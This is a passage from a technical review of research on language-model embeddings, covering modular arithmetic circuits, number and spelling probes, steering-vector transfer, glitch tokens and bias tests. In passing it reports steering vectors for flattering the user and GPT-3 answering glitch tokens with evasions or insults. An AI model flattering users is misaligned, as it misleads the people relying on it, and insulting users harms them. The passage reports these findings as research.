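The original study seemed to show that an algorithm can't be read off an embedding matrix, because its two trained models had the same circles but used different algorithms. If the reanalysis is right, these models are not a counterexample after all. The concatenating network might be one instead, since it handles the two numbers differently from the others. Whether a torus and a disc count as different algorithms depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" includes.

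McCracken and colleagues favour a broad description based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Only 10 satisfies both conditions. Similarly, the neurons of one frequency point to a set of possible answers spaced around the circle, and several frequencies together identify the right one. A prime p, such as 59, has no smaller factors to give exact remainders, so the sets are only approximate. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of p. On this description, Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out the same algorithm.

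This would make circles in an embedding matrix somewhat more informative. If nearly all networks trained on modular addition use the broad algorithm, someone who finds circles in a new network can reasonably infer that it does too. But the evidence for this comes from thousands of other networks that researchers have run, and it does not show in detail how the new network combines its inputs.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, the worked sum shows that the same embeddings can serve both a Clock and a Pizza. A network built by hand could therefore use either, which fits the general argument that one matrix is compatible with many functions. The dispute is about which procedures training produces. Both sides used gradients, logits and neuron activity as evidence. Neither could have used the embedding matrix to settle the question, because they agree about what it looks like.

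The older distinction remains in use. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes Clock and Pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for all its networks, which would make them Clocks by the original standard. It also found that adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula explained almost nothing more about the networks' logits.

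### The same dispute over other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Researchers have had a similar dispute about other groups. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks generalise the Clock by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. They studied modular addition and permutations, the ways of reordering a list, and found values from these matrices in the embeddings. In 2024, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and concluded that they rely on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one, as the even and odd numbers divide the integers. McCracken and colleagues side with the coset account and add that, in modular addition, the embeddings may contain only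 one-dimensional projections of the proposed matrices. Finding a matrix's values in the embeddings would then not show that the network multiplies such matrices. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that features based on such matrices emerge in certain two-layer networks trained on a group's complete multiplication table. Traces of these matrices in embeddings are therefore less surprising, whichever account of the computation is right.

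## Whether the model uses what its embeddings encode

The input embeddings of large language models represent numbers in wave-like and circular patterns, and they encode much of how words are spelled. Researchers can test whether the layers use this information by freezing, replacing or editing the embeddings and then running the model.

### Embeddings made from pictures

The most drastic test is to give the model input embeddings that contain no information about meaning. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) drew every token in a standard font, shrank each drawing to a small square of pixels, and used principal component analysis to turn the drawings into 1,024-entry vectors of equal norm. Bochkov kept these vectors fixed while training the rest of the model. They group tokens mainly by number of characters, because a long token squeezed into the square makes it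 darker.

The models had up to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens. At the largest size, a model with frozen pictures as its embeddings reduced its loss almost exactly as fast as the same model with trainable embeddings. So a transformer doesn't need an input matrix that places related words near each other, at least at this scale. As in the construction F = g ∘ E⁻¹, each row only has to identify its token.

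Bochkov also argues that frozen embeddings improve reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29% and its counterpart with trainable embeddings scored 11.37%. Neither score is evidence of reasoning, because each question has four options and guessing would give 25%. The 11% score probably means the model often failed to give a usable answer. The advantage is also inconsistent. Two other models with frozen embeddings, which used Mistral Nemo's vocabulary, scored 8.0% and 5.1% on the astronomy questions, lower than all three models with trainable embeddings (9.9% to 15.2%).

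Bochkov says the input embeddings stayed frozen but does not mention the output matrix. If training adjusted that matrix, as it normally does, the models still had one matrix in which words with similar uses could end up close together.

In another run, Bochkov replaced the drawings with random black and white pixels, which is close to Mendel's proposal to train GPT-2 with a frozen random table. The model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. Tokens are about as easy to tell apart by random vectors as by drawings, so the drawings probably also helped in another way, perhaps because words such as "walk" and "walked" have similar drawings.

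None of this shows that an ordinary model ignores its learned embeddings, since a model that can manage without them may still rely on them when it has them. Learned embeddings are also not always easy to replace. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models failed to find paths when their embeddings were frozen. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding letter information to the token embeddings improved models of several sizes on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection with spelling.

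Some information can't be in the embedding matrix. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) point out in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* that "dog" has the same row whether the dog bites the child or the child bites the dog, so the layers have to work out who bit whom.

### Numbers as waves

Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 have a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tested how precisely a probe could read a number's value from its input embedding. Their best probe assumes that the embeddings consist of waves. It describes every candidate number i by a fixed list of sines and cosines, s_i, and gives it the score

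(W_in x) · (W_out s_i),

where x is the embedding and W_in and W_out are matrices that the probe learns. The highest-scoring number is the probe's answer. The researchers left out a twentieth of the numbers at a time and tested the probe on those. This is possible because the waves determine where a missing number should lie.

The probe was right almost every time, and more accurate than a plain linear regression, in every model except OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings show little of the wave pattern. When the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, the probe's accuracy fell to zero.

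*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* gives evidence that models calculate with such waves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy, and looked at how each stage of each layer changed the scores of the possible answers. For 15 + 93, some stages favoured all numbers close to 108, while others favoured all even numbers. Such preferences are waves over the possible answers. The strongest fast waves, both in these preferences and in the number embeddings, had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

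The researchers then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones (periods up to about 10) from the layers' outputs.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward stages | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves from the feed-forward stages, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without fast waves from attention, they were off by less than 6. The feed-forward stages therefore mainly estimate the size of the answer, and attention mainly determines its last digit.

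These filters changed the outputs of the layers, not the embeddings, so they don't show that the waves come from E. Models trained only on addition provide some of the missing evidence. When GPT-2 XL started from random values, it developed no fast waves in its embeddings or layers, and it reached 94.4% accuracy, with frequent off-by-one errors. GPT-2 small also needed pre-trained embeddings to learn addition perfectly. The layers can therefore learn to use the waves if the embeddings supply them.

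Kadlčík and colleagues tested this more directly by editing a trained model's embeddings. In the smallest Llama 3 model, their probe decoded the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999 incorrectly. They adjusted these four embeddings to fit the probe's wave pattern and did not change the layers. The error rate on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The layers had not been trained on the new vectors, so the improvement suggests that they rely on the pattern that the other numbers' embeddings share.

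The experiment covers only four tokens in one model, and Kadlčík and colleagues do not report what happens if the embeddings move equally far in some other direction. The pattern is also not necessary for good arithmetic, since OLMo 2 32B mostly lacks it and got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

### Why arithmetic errors remain

Models still make mistakes even though their embeddings appear to encode numbers almost perfectly. Kadlčík and colleagues counted how many of these errors involved a number that their probe had decoded incorrectly.

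| Model | Addition errors | Share with a misread number | Subtraction errors | Share with a misread number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0% |

These shares mean little unless we know how often the misread numbers occur in the problems, which we can work out for Llama 3 1B. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, so the only misread number was 4, which occurs in 0.4% of all such sums. It was involved in 4.6% of the errors, more than ten times its share of the sums. In the subtractions, which used numbers up to 999, the misread numbers occur in 0.6% of the problems but only 0.4% of the errors. Poor encoding therefore seems to matter for some additions, but at least 95% of this model's errors must have another cause.

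Later layers may lose a correct answer that earlier layers computed. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to read the correct result from the activations in each layer of Llama 3.2 3B. The model got 9.6% of multiplications wrong, and in 26% of those cases a probe in at least one layer found the right result. It got 94% of divisions wrong, and a probe found the right result in 94% of those cases. This count is generous because the right result only has to be found in one layer, and a trained probe may do some of the arithmetic itself.

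The researchers therefore also tried changing the activations. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they shifted an upper layer's activations towards a vector that the probe reads as the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The experiment shows that the upper layers respond to numbers written as waves, but not that the model already had the answer, because the researchers supplied it and chose the best strength of shift for each layer. In a cruder test, they deleted one layer that often turned a correct result into a wrong one, and Llama 3.2 3B's multiplication accuracy rose from 90.4% to 92.9%. Such deletions helped in four of the six cases tested.

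These models split larger numbers into pieces of up to three digits. No single row of E holds the value of 4,250,117, so the layers have to combine the rows for its parts. Štefánik and colleagues found that a probe could read the second-to-last piece of a number from the vector at the last piece with 99% accuracy. The probe's accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three pieces and was close to zero for the fifth piece back.

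### How much spelling the embeddings hold

A model that receives "cat" as one token is not given the letters c, a and t, but its embeddings still contain a good deal of information about spelling. Itzhak and Levy report in *Models In a Spelling Bee* that the embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2 each contain enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary correctly.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict from a token's static embedding whether the token contains that letter. They used equal numbers of tokens with and without the letter, and kept related forms such as "walk" and "walked" on the same side of the training/test split. They scored the probes by F1, which is lowered by both missed letters and false alarms. A perfect probe scores 100, and guessing scores about 50.

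| Embeddings | F1 for the presence of a letter | F1 with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT (cased) | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 67.6 | 49.6 |

GloVe's result shows that some spelling can be learned from the words that appear near a word. For example, about 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a vector that encodes that a word is an adverb also carries information about its letters. Kaushal and Mahowald found that grammar explains only part of the result. They suggest that models also learn spelling from inconsistent tokenisation, since the same string may be one token in some places and several shorter tokens in others.

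Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave their probes the harder task of naming the exact letter in each of the first five positions of a token. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the probes identified the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, but did worse with each later position. When prompted with a few examples of spelling, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of the tokens without a mistake. The model can therefore spell much better than a probe can read spelling from its embeddings.

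Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, is the extreme case. The probes found little or no spelling information in its embeddings, not even the first letter, yet it spelled 58.9% of the tokens correctly. Each row apparently identifies the token to the layers, whose weights store its spelling. A failed probe on E is therefore no evidence that a model lacks the information.

To see where the missing letters come from, Hiraoka and Inui also trained probes on activations. After an early peak, accuracy fell, then rose sharply partway through the model (a little before the middle in Llama 3 8B) until the probes identified letters in every position almost perfectly. In three of the four models (all but Amber), attention to the word being spelled was strongest in the same layer as this rise. In Llama 3 8B, disabling the 100 neurons that contributed most to the first or second letter did little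 harm, but disabling those for later letters did more.

The researchers took these layer-by-layer scores at the position where the model predicts the next letter, not at the word itself. For the third letter of "token", they probed the vector at the "o" that the model had just written, because the model predicts the "k" from that vector. The sharp rise therefore shows at which layers spelling information reaches that position. The drop in accuracy that they report just after the embedding stage may partly reflect the switch from the word's embedding to this vector.

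### Whether models use the spelling in their embeddings

In *linear encoding of character level information in gpt j*, MW and JB edited individual embeddings to test whether GPT-J uses the spelling information they encode. They first trained 26 linear probes, one for each first letter. Choosing the probe whose direction was closest to a token's embedding gave the right first letter for 98.7% of tokens. When prompted, GPT-J named the right letter for 96.7%.

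They then took a token such as " peace", removed the part of its embedding that lies along the P direction, and put the altered vector into the prompt. GPT-J still gave the correct first letter for about 94.5% of the tokens they tried. In a stronger edit, they reversed that part instead of removing it, so the vector pointed away from P. GPT-J then got the first letter wrong for 25.2% of the tokens.

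After the reversal, 91% of GPT-J's wrong answers were another letter of the same token, most often the second. General damage to the vector would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so GPT-J does seem to use the letter directions. But simply choosing the closest letter direction would have got 97.5% of the reversed tokens wrong, about four times as many as GPT-J did. The model must therefore have another source for the first letter, perhaps other directions in the embedding or facts that the layers store about each token.

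GPT-J can also fail to use spelling information that its embeddings encode. When MW and JB asked it whether a token contains a given letter, it did little better than guessing and tended to answer yes to everything. Yet probes can answer the same question from its embeddings, and GPT-J can often spell the word when it writes one letter at a time.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a similar failure in newer models. They asked versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always said 1. Yet linear probes could read letter counts from the early and middle layers.

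To locate the problem, Datta and colleagues used interchange interventions between similar prompts with different answers. Some components raised the score of the correct count, but a few near the end of the network, mostly feed-forward stages in the last two layers, lowered it. The researchers conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The interventions support the claim about suppression better than the claim about counting, because the researchers used only pairs in which the model already leaned towards the right answer on the first prompt.

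### Transferring a direction from one model to another

Lee and colleagues found perhaps the most striking link between embedding geometry and what happens in the layers. Steering vectors are directions that make a behaviour more or less likely when added to a model's activations. Researchers normally have to run a model to find its steering vectors. Lee and colleagues took a steering vector from one model and worked out how to translate it for another using only the two models' output matrices.

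The method needs two models with the same vocabulary. Lee and colleagues picked 100,000 tokens and used least squares to find the matrix A that best turns each token's output vector u in the source model into its output vector in the target model. If v is a steering vector from the source, they added

α A v

to the activations of the target, where α sets the strength. The models can have different widths, because A need not be square.

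The last step of a transformer suggests why this might work. Ignoring normalisation, adding v just before the scoring step changes a token's logit by u · v, where u is the token's output vector. In the target model, that token's output vector is approximately Au, so adding Av changes the logit by (Au) · (Av). The two changes agree, apart from a common factor, if A preserves angles. So besides a good linear fit, the method needs the angles between tokens' output vectors to be similar in the two models, as Lee and colleagues had found in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, its effect on the logits can partly persist because each layer adds to the same running sum, although the layers in between may change it.

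They tested the method on seven behaviours in Llama 3, including refusing requests, flattering the user and preferring immediate rewards. Each test question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. When they steered the 8-billion-parameter model with vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, its preferences usually changed much as they did with its own vectors. In GPT-2, they subtracted a translated toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to produce offensive text. In most cases, this reduced toxicity about as much as subtracting the model's own vector did.

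The translated vectors also point towards similar words. A vector for preferring immediate rewards, taken from the 8-billion-parameter model and translated for the 3-billion one, was close to the output vectors for "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

The transfer worked better in some cases than in others, and it has only been shown within a family of models. Gemma 2 models have much less similar token geometry, and Lee and colleagues did not try to steer them. They also do not report a control in which A is fitted to mismatched tokens, which would show how much of the effect depends on matching each token to its counterpart.

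The result is evidence about the output matrix more than the input matrix. In the larger, untied Llama 3 models, the input vectors do not line up across sizes, so the argument for the transfer gives no reason to expect a map between input matrices to work. GPT-2's input and output matrices are tied, and Lopardo and colleagues found that the shared matrix in other tied models mostly has the geometry of an output matrix. Someone also had to run the source model to find the vector that produces the behaviour, and the output matrices were used only to translate that vector.

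### What happens to the embedding in later layers

If e is a token's static embedding and o₁ to oₙ are the outputs that the layers add to it, the running sum becomes

h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ.

The embedding e disappears from the hidden state h only if some of the layer outputs cancel it, but it can become a very small part of the total. Suppose e has length 1 and the outputs add up to a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine between h and e is then 1/√101, or about 0.10, even though h still contains all of e. So a low similarity to the static embedding doesn't show that the model has erased it, and a high similarity doesn't show that later layers still use it.

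Number tokens keep their values through most of the network. Štefánik and colleagues placed numbers in recipes, medical codes, dates and word problems, and could usually recover them from any layer with more than 80% accuracy. A probe trained on one middle layer generally worked on the other layers. The researchers attribute this persistence mainly to the running sum, because the output of attention alone largely lacked the wave pattern.

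However, the format changes between layers. Probes from the middle layers worked poorly on the first and last layers. The input and output embeddings spread a number's value over many waves, while the middle layers of most models use only a few. Knowing how E encodes a number is therefore not enough to know how a middle layer encodes it.

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, measured how deep into the model a word's own vector still affects the answer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions such as what month comes two months after January. In one intervention, they shifted the vector at "January" towards the average vector for another month. In the other, they shifted the vector at the last token of the question, where the model predicts the answer, towards the average for questions with a different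 answer.

Changing the vector at the month affected the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the vector at the last token affected it in roughly the last third. Changing the interval instead of the month gave the same pattern, as did questions about weekdays and clock times. By the last third, the model has evidently moved what it needs from "January" to the end of the question. The vector at "January" may still encode the month, but changing it no longer affects the answer.

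They also compared vectors from Wikipedia text with the model's predictions from them. In the early layers, the angle between two different tokens' vectors did not indicate how similar the predictions were. In the last third of the layers, smaller angles began to correspond to more similar predictions. Euclidean distance did not show this relation, because it also depends on the vectors' lengths. Cosines between vectors late in the network therefore reflect what the model is about to predict, but cosines between input embeddings may not.

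Haim and McNamee also replaced the direction of a vector while keeping its length. This changed the answer when they did it to the last token in late layers, but had little effect when they did it to the month or interval in any layer. The second result is puzzling because, close to the input, giving "January" the direction of "February" is almost the same as writing "February" in the question, which should change the answer. Until someone explains this, the experiment is weak evidence that direction doesn't matter in early layers.

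A model can build a vector for a word without using that word's row in E. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when a model receives a word as single characters, the vectors at those positions come to resemble the output vector for the whole word. When the researchers stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another, starting in an early layer, the models did worse at their tasks. Starting in a later layer made little difference, because by then the models had recovered the words needed for the tasks.

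## Whether the geometry predicts behaviour

Researchers have used embedding geometry to predict which tokens a model will mishandle and whether it will treat some groups of people worse than others. The predictions about tokens work well for those that hardly occurred in training, but the predictions about unequal treatment have mostly failed.

### Tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the first case by accident. They had clustered the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J with k-means and were looking up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. The same odd strings kept appearing, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", usually for clusters they didn't belong to. Many of these tokens were among the closest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 vectors. The researchers had guessed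 wrongly that they had the shortest vectors.

GPT-3 uses the same tokens, so they asked it to repeat the strings. It often failed in bizarre ways. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it responded to other strings with evasions or insults. Their search, which they call somewhat ad hoc, produced 374 candidates. They judged 133 of these truly strange, while ChatGPT or GPT-3 could readily repeat the other 241.

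Readers of the post traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The likely explanation is that the members' usernames were common in the text used to build the vocabulary, but that OpenAI removed such comments before training the models. The vocabulary therefore contained tokens that hardly ever appeared in the training text.

Distance from the centroid was an unreliable sign of such tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins's follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, compared three models, giving each a few examples of repeated strings before asking it to repeat 85 strange tokens.

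| Model | Where the odd tokens tend to lie | Odd tokens repeated | Ordinary words repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | closest to the centroid | 21% | 82% |
| GPT-J | closest to the centroid | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | farthest from the centroid | 51% | 98% |

In GPT-2 small, the token " TheNitrome" lies 1.54 from the centroid, compared with an average of 3.39 for all tokens. In GPT-2 XL, it lies 3.32 away, compared with an average of 1.84, and the tokens closest to the centroid are common ones such as " It" and " That". A rule based on GPT-2 small that treats tokens near the centroid as poorly trained would therefore pick out some of the best-trained tokens in GPT-2 XL.

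### Why unseen tokens stand out

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, replaced the centroid rule with two indicators based on how training changes each table. They use the term "under-trained" for tokens that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data.

In the output matrix U, every prediction changes the rows of all tokens, including those that do not occur in the text. With plain gradient descent, the row u_i of token i changes by

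Δu_i = η (y_i − p_i) h,

where h is the final vector, p_i is the probability the model gave to token i, y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and η is the learning rate. For a token that never occurs, y_i is always 0, so every update pushes its row away from h. The final vectors do not average out to zero, so these pushes add up in the direction opposite to their mean. All unseen tokens therefore drift the same way and end up pointing in a similar direction. Whether this places them near the centroid or far from it depends on where the other tokens lie, which may be why the centroid rule reversed between models.

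Land and Bartolo therefore measure how close a token is to the unseen tokens themselves. They take n tokens that the model almost certainly never saw, average their output vectors, and calculate every token's cosine distance from the average:

u_ref = (u_1 + … + u_n) / n

distance_i = 1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_ref‖).

Suitable reference tokens include placeholders reserved for later use and byte values that never occur in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of vocabularies for Indian languages, added dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training to ensure it had suitable reference tokens.

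In a separate input matrix E, by contrast, only weight decay can change the row of an absent token. If weight decay of strength λ applies to the whole table, each step multiplies the row by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps its length is

‖e_T‖ = (1 − ηλ)^T ‖e_0‖.

For example, a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1 shrink the row to 5% of its original length over 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the row keeps its starting length, which is typically small.

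| Design | Indicator | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tables | short row in E | Unused rows shrink or start short, and training lengthens the others. |
| One tied table | small cosine distance from u_ref | The researcher knows some tokens that the model never saw. |

Row length is more convenient because it needs no reference tokens, but it does not suit tied models. Land and Bartolo also tried subtracting the mean vector or removing the first principal component before measuring cosine distances, but neither consistently improved the results.

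### The check on OLMo

The indicators rank tokens by how suspicious they look, but they do not show where in the ranking the failures stop. Land and Bartolo therefore run the model on each token in the top 2%, using three prompts that would make a model repeat almost any normal token. One prompt shows a device that has already repeated the token many times. They count a token as a confirmed failure if its probability stays below 1% across all three prompts.

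A test of the ranking applied the same prompts to every suitable token in OLMo 1.7, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 tokens with the shortest input vectors.

The ranking's list of 993 tokens included 175 of the 191 that failed (92%). A random choice of 993 tokens would have included about four. Of the listed tokens, 18% failed, and a perfect ranking would have raised this to just 19%, because there were 191 failures in total. About one in 3,000 of the unlisted tokens failed. Indicators based on the output matrix did equally well, with 177 to 179 confirmed tokens.

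OLMo's training text is public, so researchers could also test the claim about training directly. All the indicators correlated strongly with how often each token had occurred in that text, for common tokens as well as rare ones. This evidence is stronger than that for most claims about embeddings, because researchers could compare the geometry with both the text and the model's behaviour.

The prompts are still necessary, because the share of the list that fails varies enormously between models.

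| Model | Tables | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | separate | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% |
| Pythia 6.7B | separate | 993 | 14 | 1.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | tied | 999 | 49 | 5% |
| Gemma 7B | tied | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| GPT-J | separate | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | separate | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 2B | tied | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | separate | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

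Much of the variation comes from the mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. Pythia's vocabulary was built from the same collection of text as its training data, and it has few failing tokens. GPT-J reused GPT-2's vocabulary but trained on different text, and it has about four times as many failing tokens as GPT-2 medium. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed failure in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. A single document can be enough to create a bad token. Land and Bartolo traced several in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one file that demonstrated very long variable names in Java.

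Models with the same vocabulary can get different results. Gemma 2B and 7B have the same tokens, but the smaller model failed on almost four times as many.

Land and Bartolo also found that many of the under-trained tokens in the first Gemma models contain the long s. They did not test Gemma-2-2B, the model Miyashita studied, but their finding suggests that such old spellings were rare in its training text. Miyashita had inferred from these spellings that Google trained Gemma on many historical books.

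Sometimes the geometry is better evidence than prompting of whether a token occurred in training. The vectors for Jamba's start-of-text token show clearly that it did, yet the model never gave the token a probability much above one in 100 million, presumably because it only ever appears as input. Judged by the prompting test alone, the token would seem untrained.

### When weight decay changes

Whether unseen tokens have short input vectors depends on a training setting that developers often do not document. Land and Bartolo found three versions of this setting.

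In OLMo 1.7, weight decay applies to the embeddings, and the input vectors of unseen tokens have lengths close to zero. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so short input vectors were not a usable sign of unseen tokens, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output matrix instead. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, weight decay affects only the weights used in the current step, so the vectors of unseen tokens don't shrink to zero, although they are still shorter than most.

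Someone who knew only the matrix could wrongly conclude that the first OLMo model has no under-trained tokens. The two versions share a vocabulary and much of their design, and the indicator differs between them because one setting was changed.

### Long vectors in gpt-oss

In September 2025, a researcher plotted the lengths of the input vectors in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The vectors for about 936 tokens formed a separate group with lengths around 2. These tokens were mostly reserved tokens and unused byte values, as Land and Bartolo's rule predicts. The researcher suggested that the number of training steps could be calculated from the average length of these vectors, using the formula for weight decay. The calculation would also require the starting length, the learning rate and the strength of the weight decay.

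The longest vectors belonged to English tokens such as " accordingly" (247), " code" (244) and "The" (233). Surprisingly, many strange tokens also had vectors with lengths of about 200, including fragments of Abkhaz and the names of Chinese lottery and adult websites. If the model had never seen these tokens, weight decay should have made their vectors short.

GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary, so the researcher tested some of the tokens on it. Asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word. The researcher then took about 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked five OpenAI models, four times each, to translate them and name the language. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly.

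All these tokens have unusually long vectors, so length does not show which of them GPT-5 can read. The comparison is also indirect, because the lengths come from gpt-oss and the answers from GPT-5, whose embeddings are not public. The two models share a vocabulary but may have been trained on different text.

The researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained its models on phrases from adult websites. The translations support this claim better than the lengths do. If a model has separate tables, the row of a token that never occurred in training contains no information about its meaning, so a model that translates the token correctly must have seen it. A wrong answer is weaker evidence, since the model may have seen the token too rarely to learn what it means. The researcher also suggested that some of the phrases came from GitHub. The number of GitHub search results for a token correlated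 at 0.45 with the number of correct answers, but phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too.

One reader objected that several causes affect the length of an embedding and that only experiments could separate them. For example, the researcher suggested that English words such as " accordingly" have long vectors because the last stage of training concentrated on reasoning and code, or because training makes especially large changes to words used in reasoning. Frequency could explain "The" equally well. The reader also pointed out that the argument from weight decay assumes separate input and output tables.

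In Miyashita's analysis of gpt-oss-120b, the largest singular value of the output matrix is 21.8. No row of a matrix can be longer than its largest singular value, so input vectors with lengths above 200 must belong to a different matrix.

Miyashita also ranked the tokens of this output matrix by the sum of the absolute values of each row's coordinates along the singular directions. This score is meant to show how strongly a token takes part in the dominant directions, but it is largely another measure of the row's length. The average score was 9.95. Reserved tokens scored lowest, at about 0.63, followed by a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling strings at about 0.87. That group also included a token about a plant encyclopedia that users had already reported as a glitch token.

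The same kind of token therefore ranks at the top in one table and near the bottom in the other. Land and Bartolo's usual indicator for models with separate tables would have missed the lottery tokens, but they can be identified from the output matrix. Neither analysis explains the difference. Miyashita's cutoff flagged 9,819 tokens, almost 5% of the vocabulary, but how many of them fail is unknown until they are compared with labelled glitch tokens.

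### Failures that the ranking misses

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it, and count its characters. They call a token a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. Under this wider definition, between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary were glitch tokens, whereas Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1%.

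In Llama 3.1 8B, 22,026 tokens failed. The most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary is about 2,565 tokens, so even if all of them failed, they would account for only 12% of the failures. Tokens that fail only the counting task make up 15 to 29% of the total, so that task is not the main reason for the difference.

Many of these failures probably depend on what the layers can do with a token rather than on whether the token was under-trained. Llama 3.1 70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model, but 28% fewer of its tokens failed (15,878). Under-training is therefore only one of several causes of failure, and short vectors are a sign of only that cause.

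Tang and colleagues also compared ways of repairing glitch tokens. An earlier method, GlitchEdit, changes the embeddings of the failing tokens and fixed an average of 58% of them. The models' behaviour therefore depends on these embeddings, although the new embeddings may partly compensate for a weakness in the layers. GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged and replaces each failing token with other tokens that spell the same string. It fixed 85%, so the models could usually handle the string when it was encoded with different tokens.

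Other recent work relies less on embedding geometry. Wu, Gao and colleagues argue in *GlitchMiner* that methods based on patterns in the embeddings do not carry over well to new models. They instead run the model and search for the tokens that make its predictions most uncertain. *LiteToken* (2026) looks for tokens that were frequent while the vocabulary was being built but rare in the finished tokenisation. In the Qwen models, for example, " includ" lost most of its uses once " include" and " including" had their own tokens. This method needs the tokeniser and some text, but not the embeddings.

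### Testing embeddings for social bias

The usual way to look for social bias in embeddings is the word-embedding association test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They modelled it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words with categories, and replaced reaction times with cosine similarities.

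The test uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For example, X and Y can be men's and women's names, and A and B words about careers and families. The association of a word w is

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B),

and the effect size is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y).

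Researchers judge whether a result could be due to chance by dividing the target words into two equal groups in many other ways and counting how often the difference is at least as large as in the original grouping.

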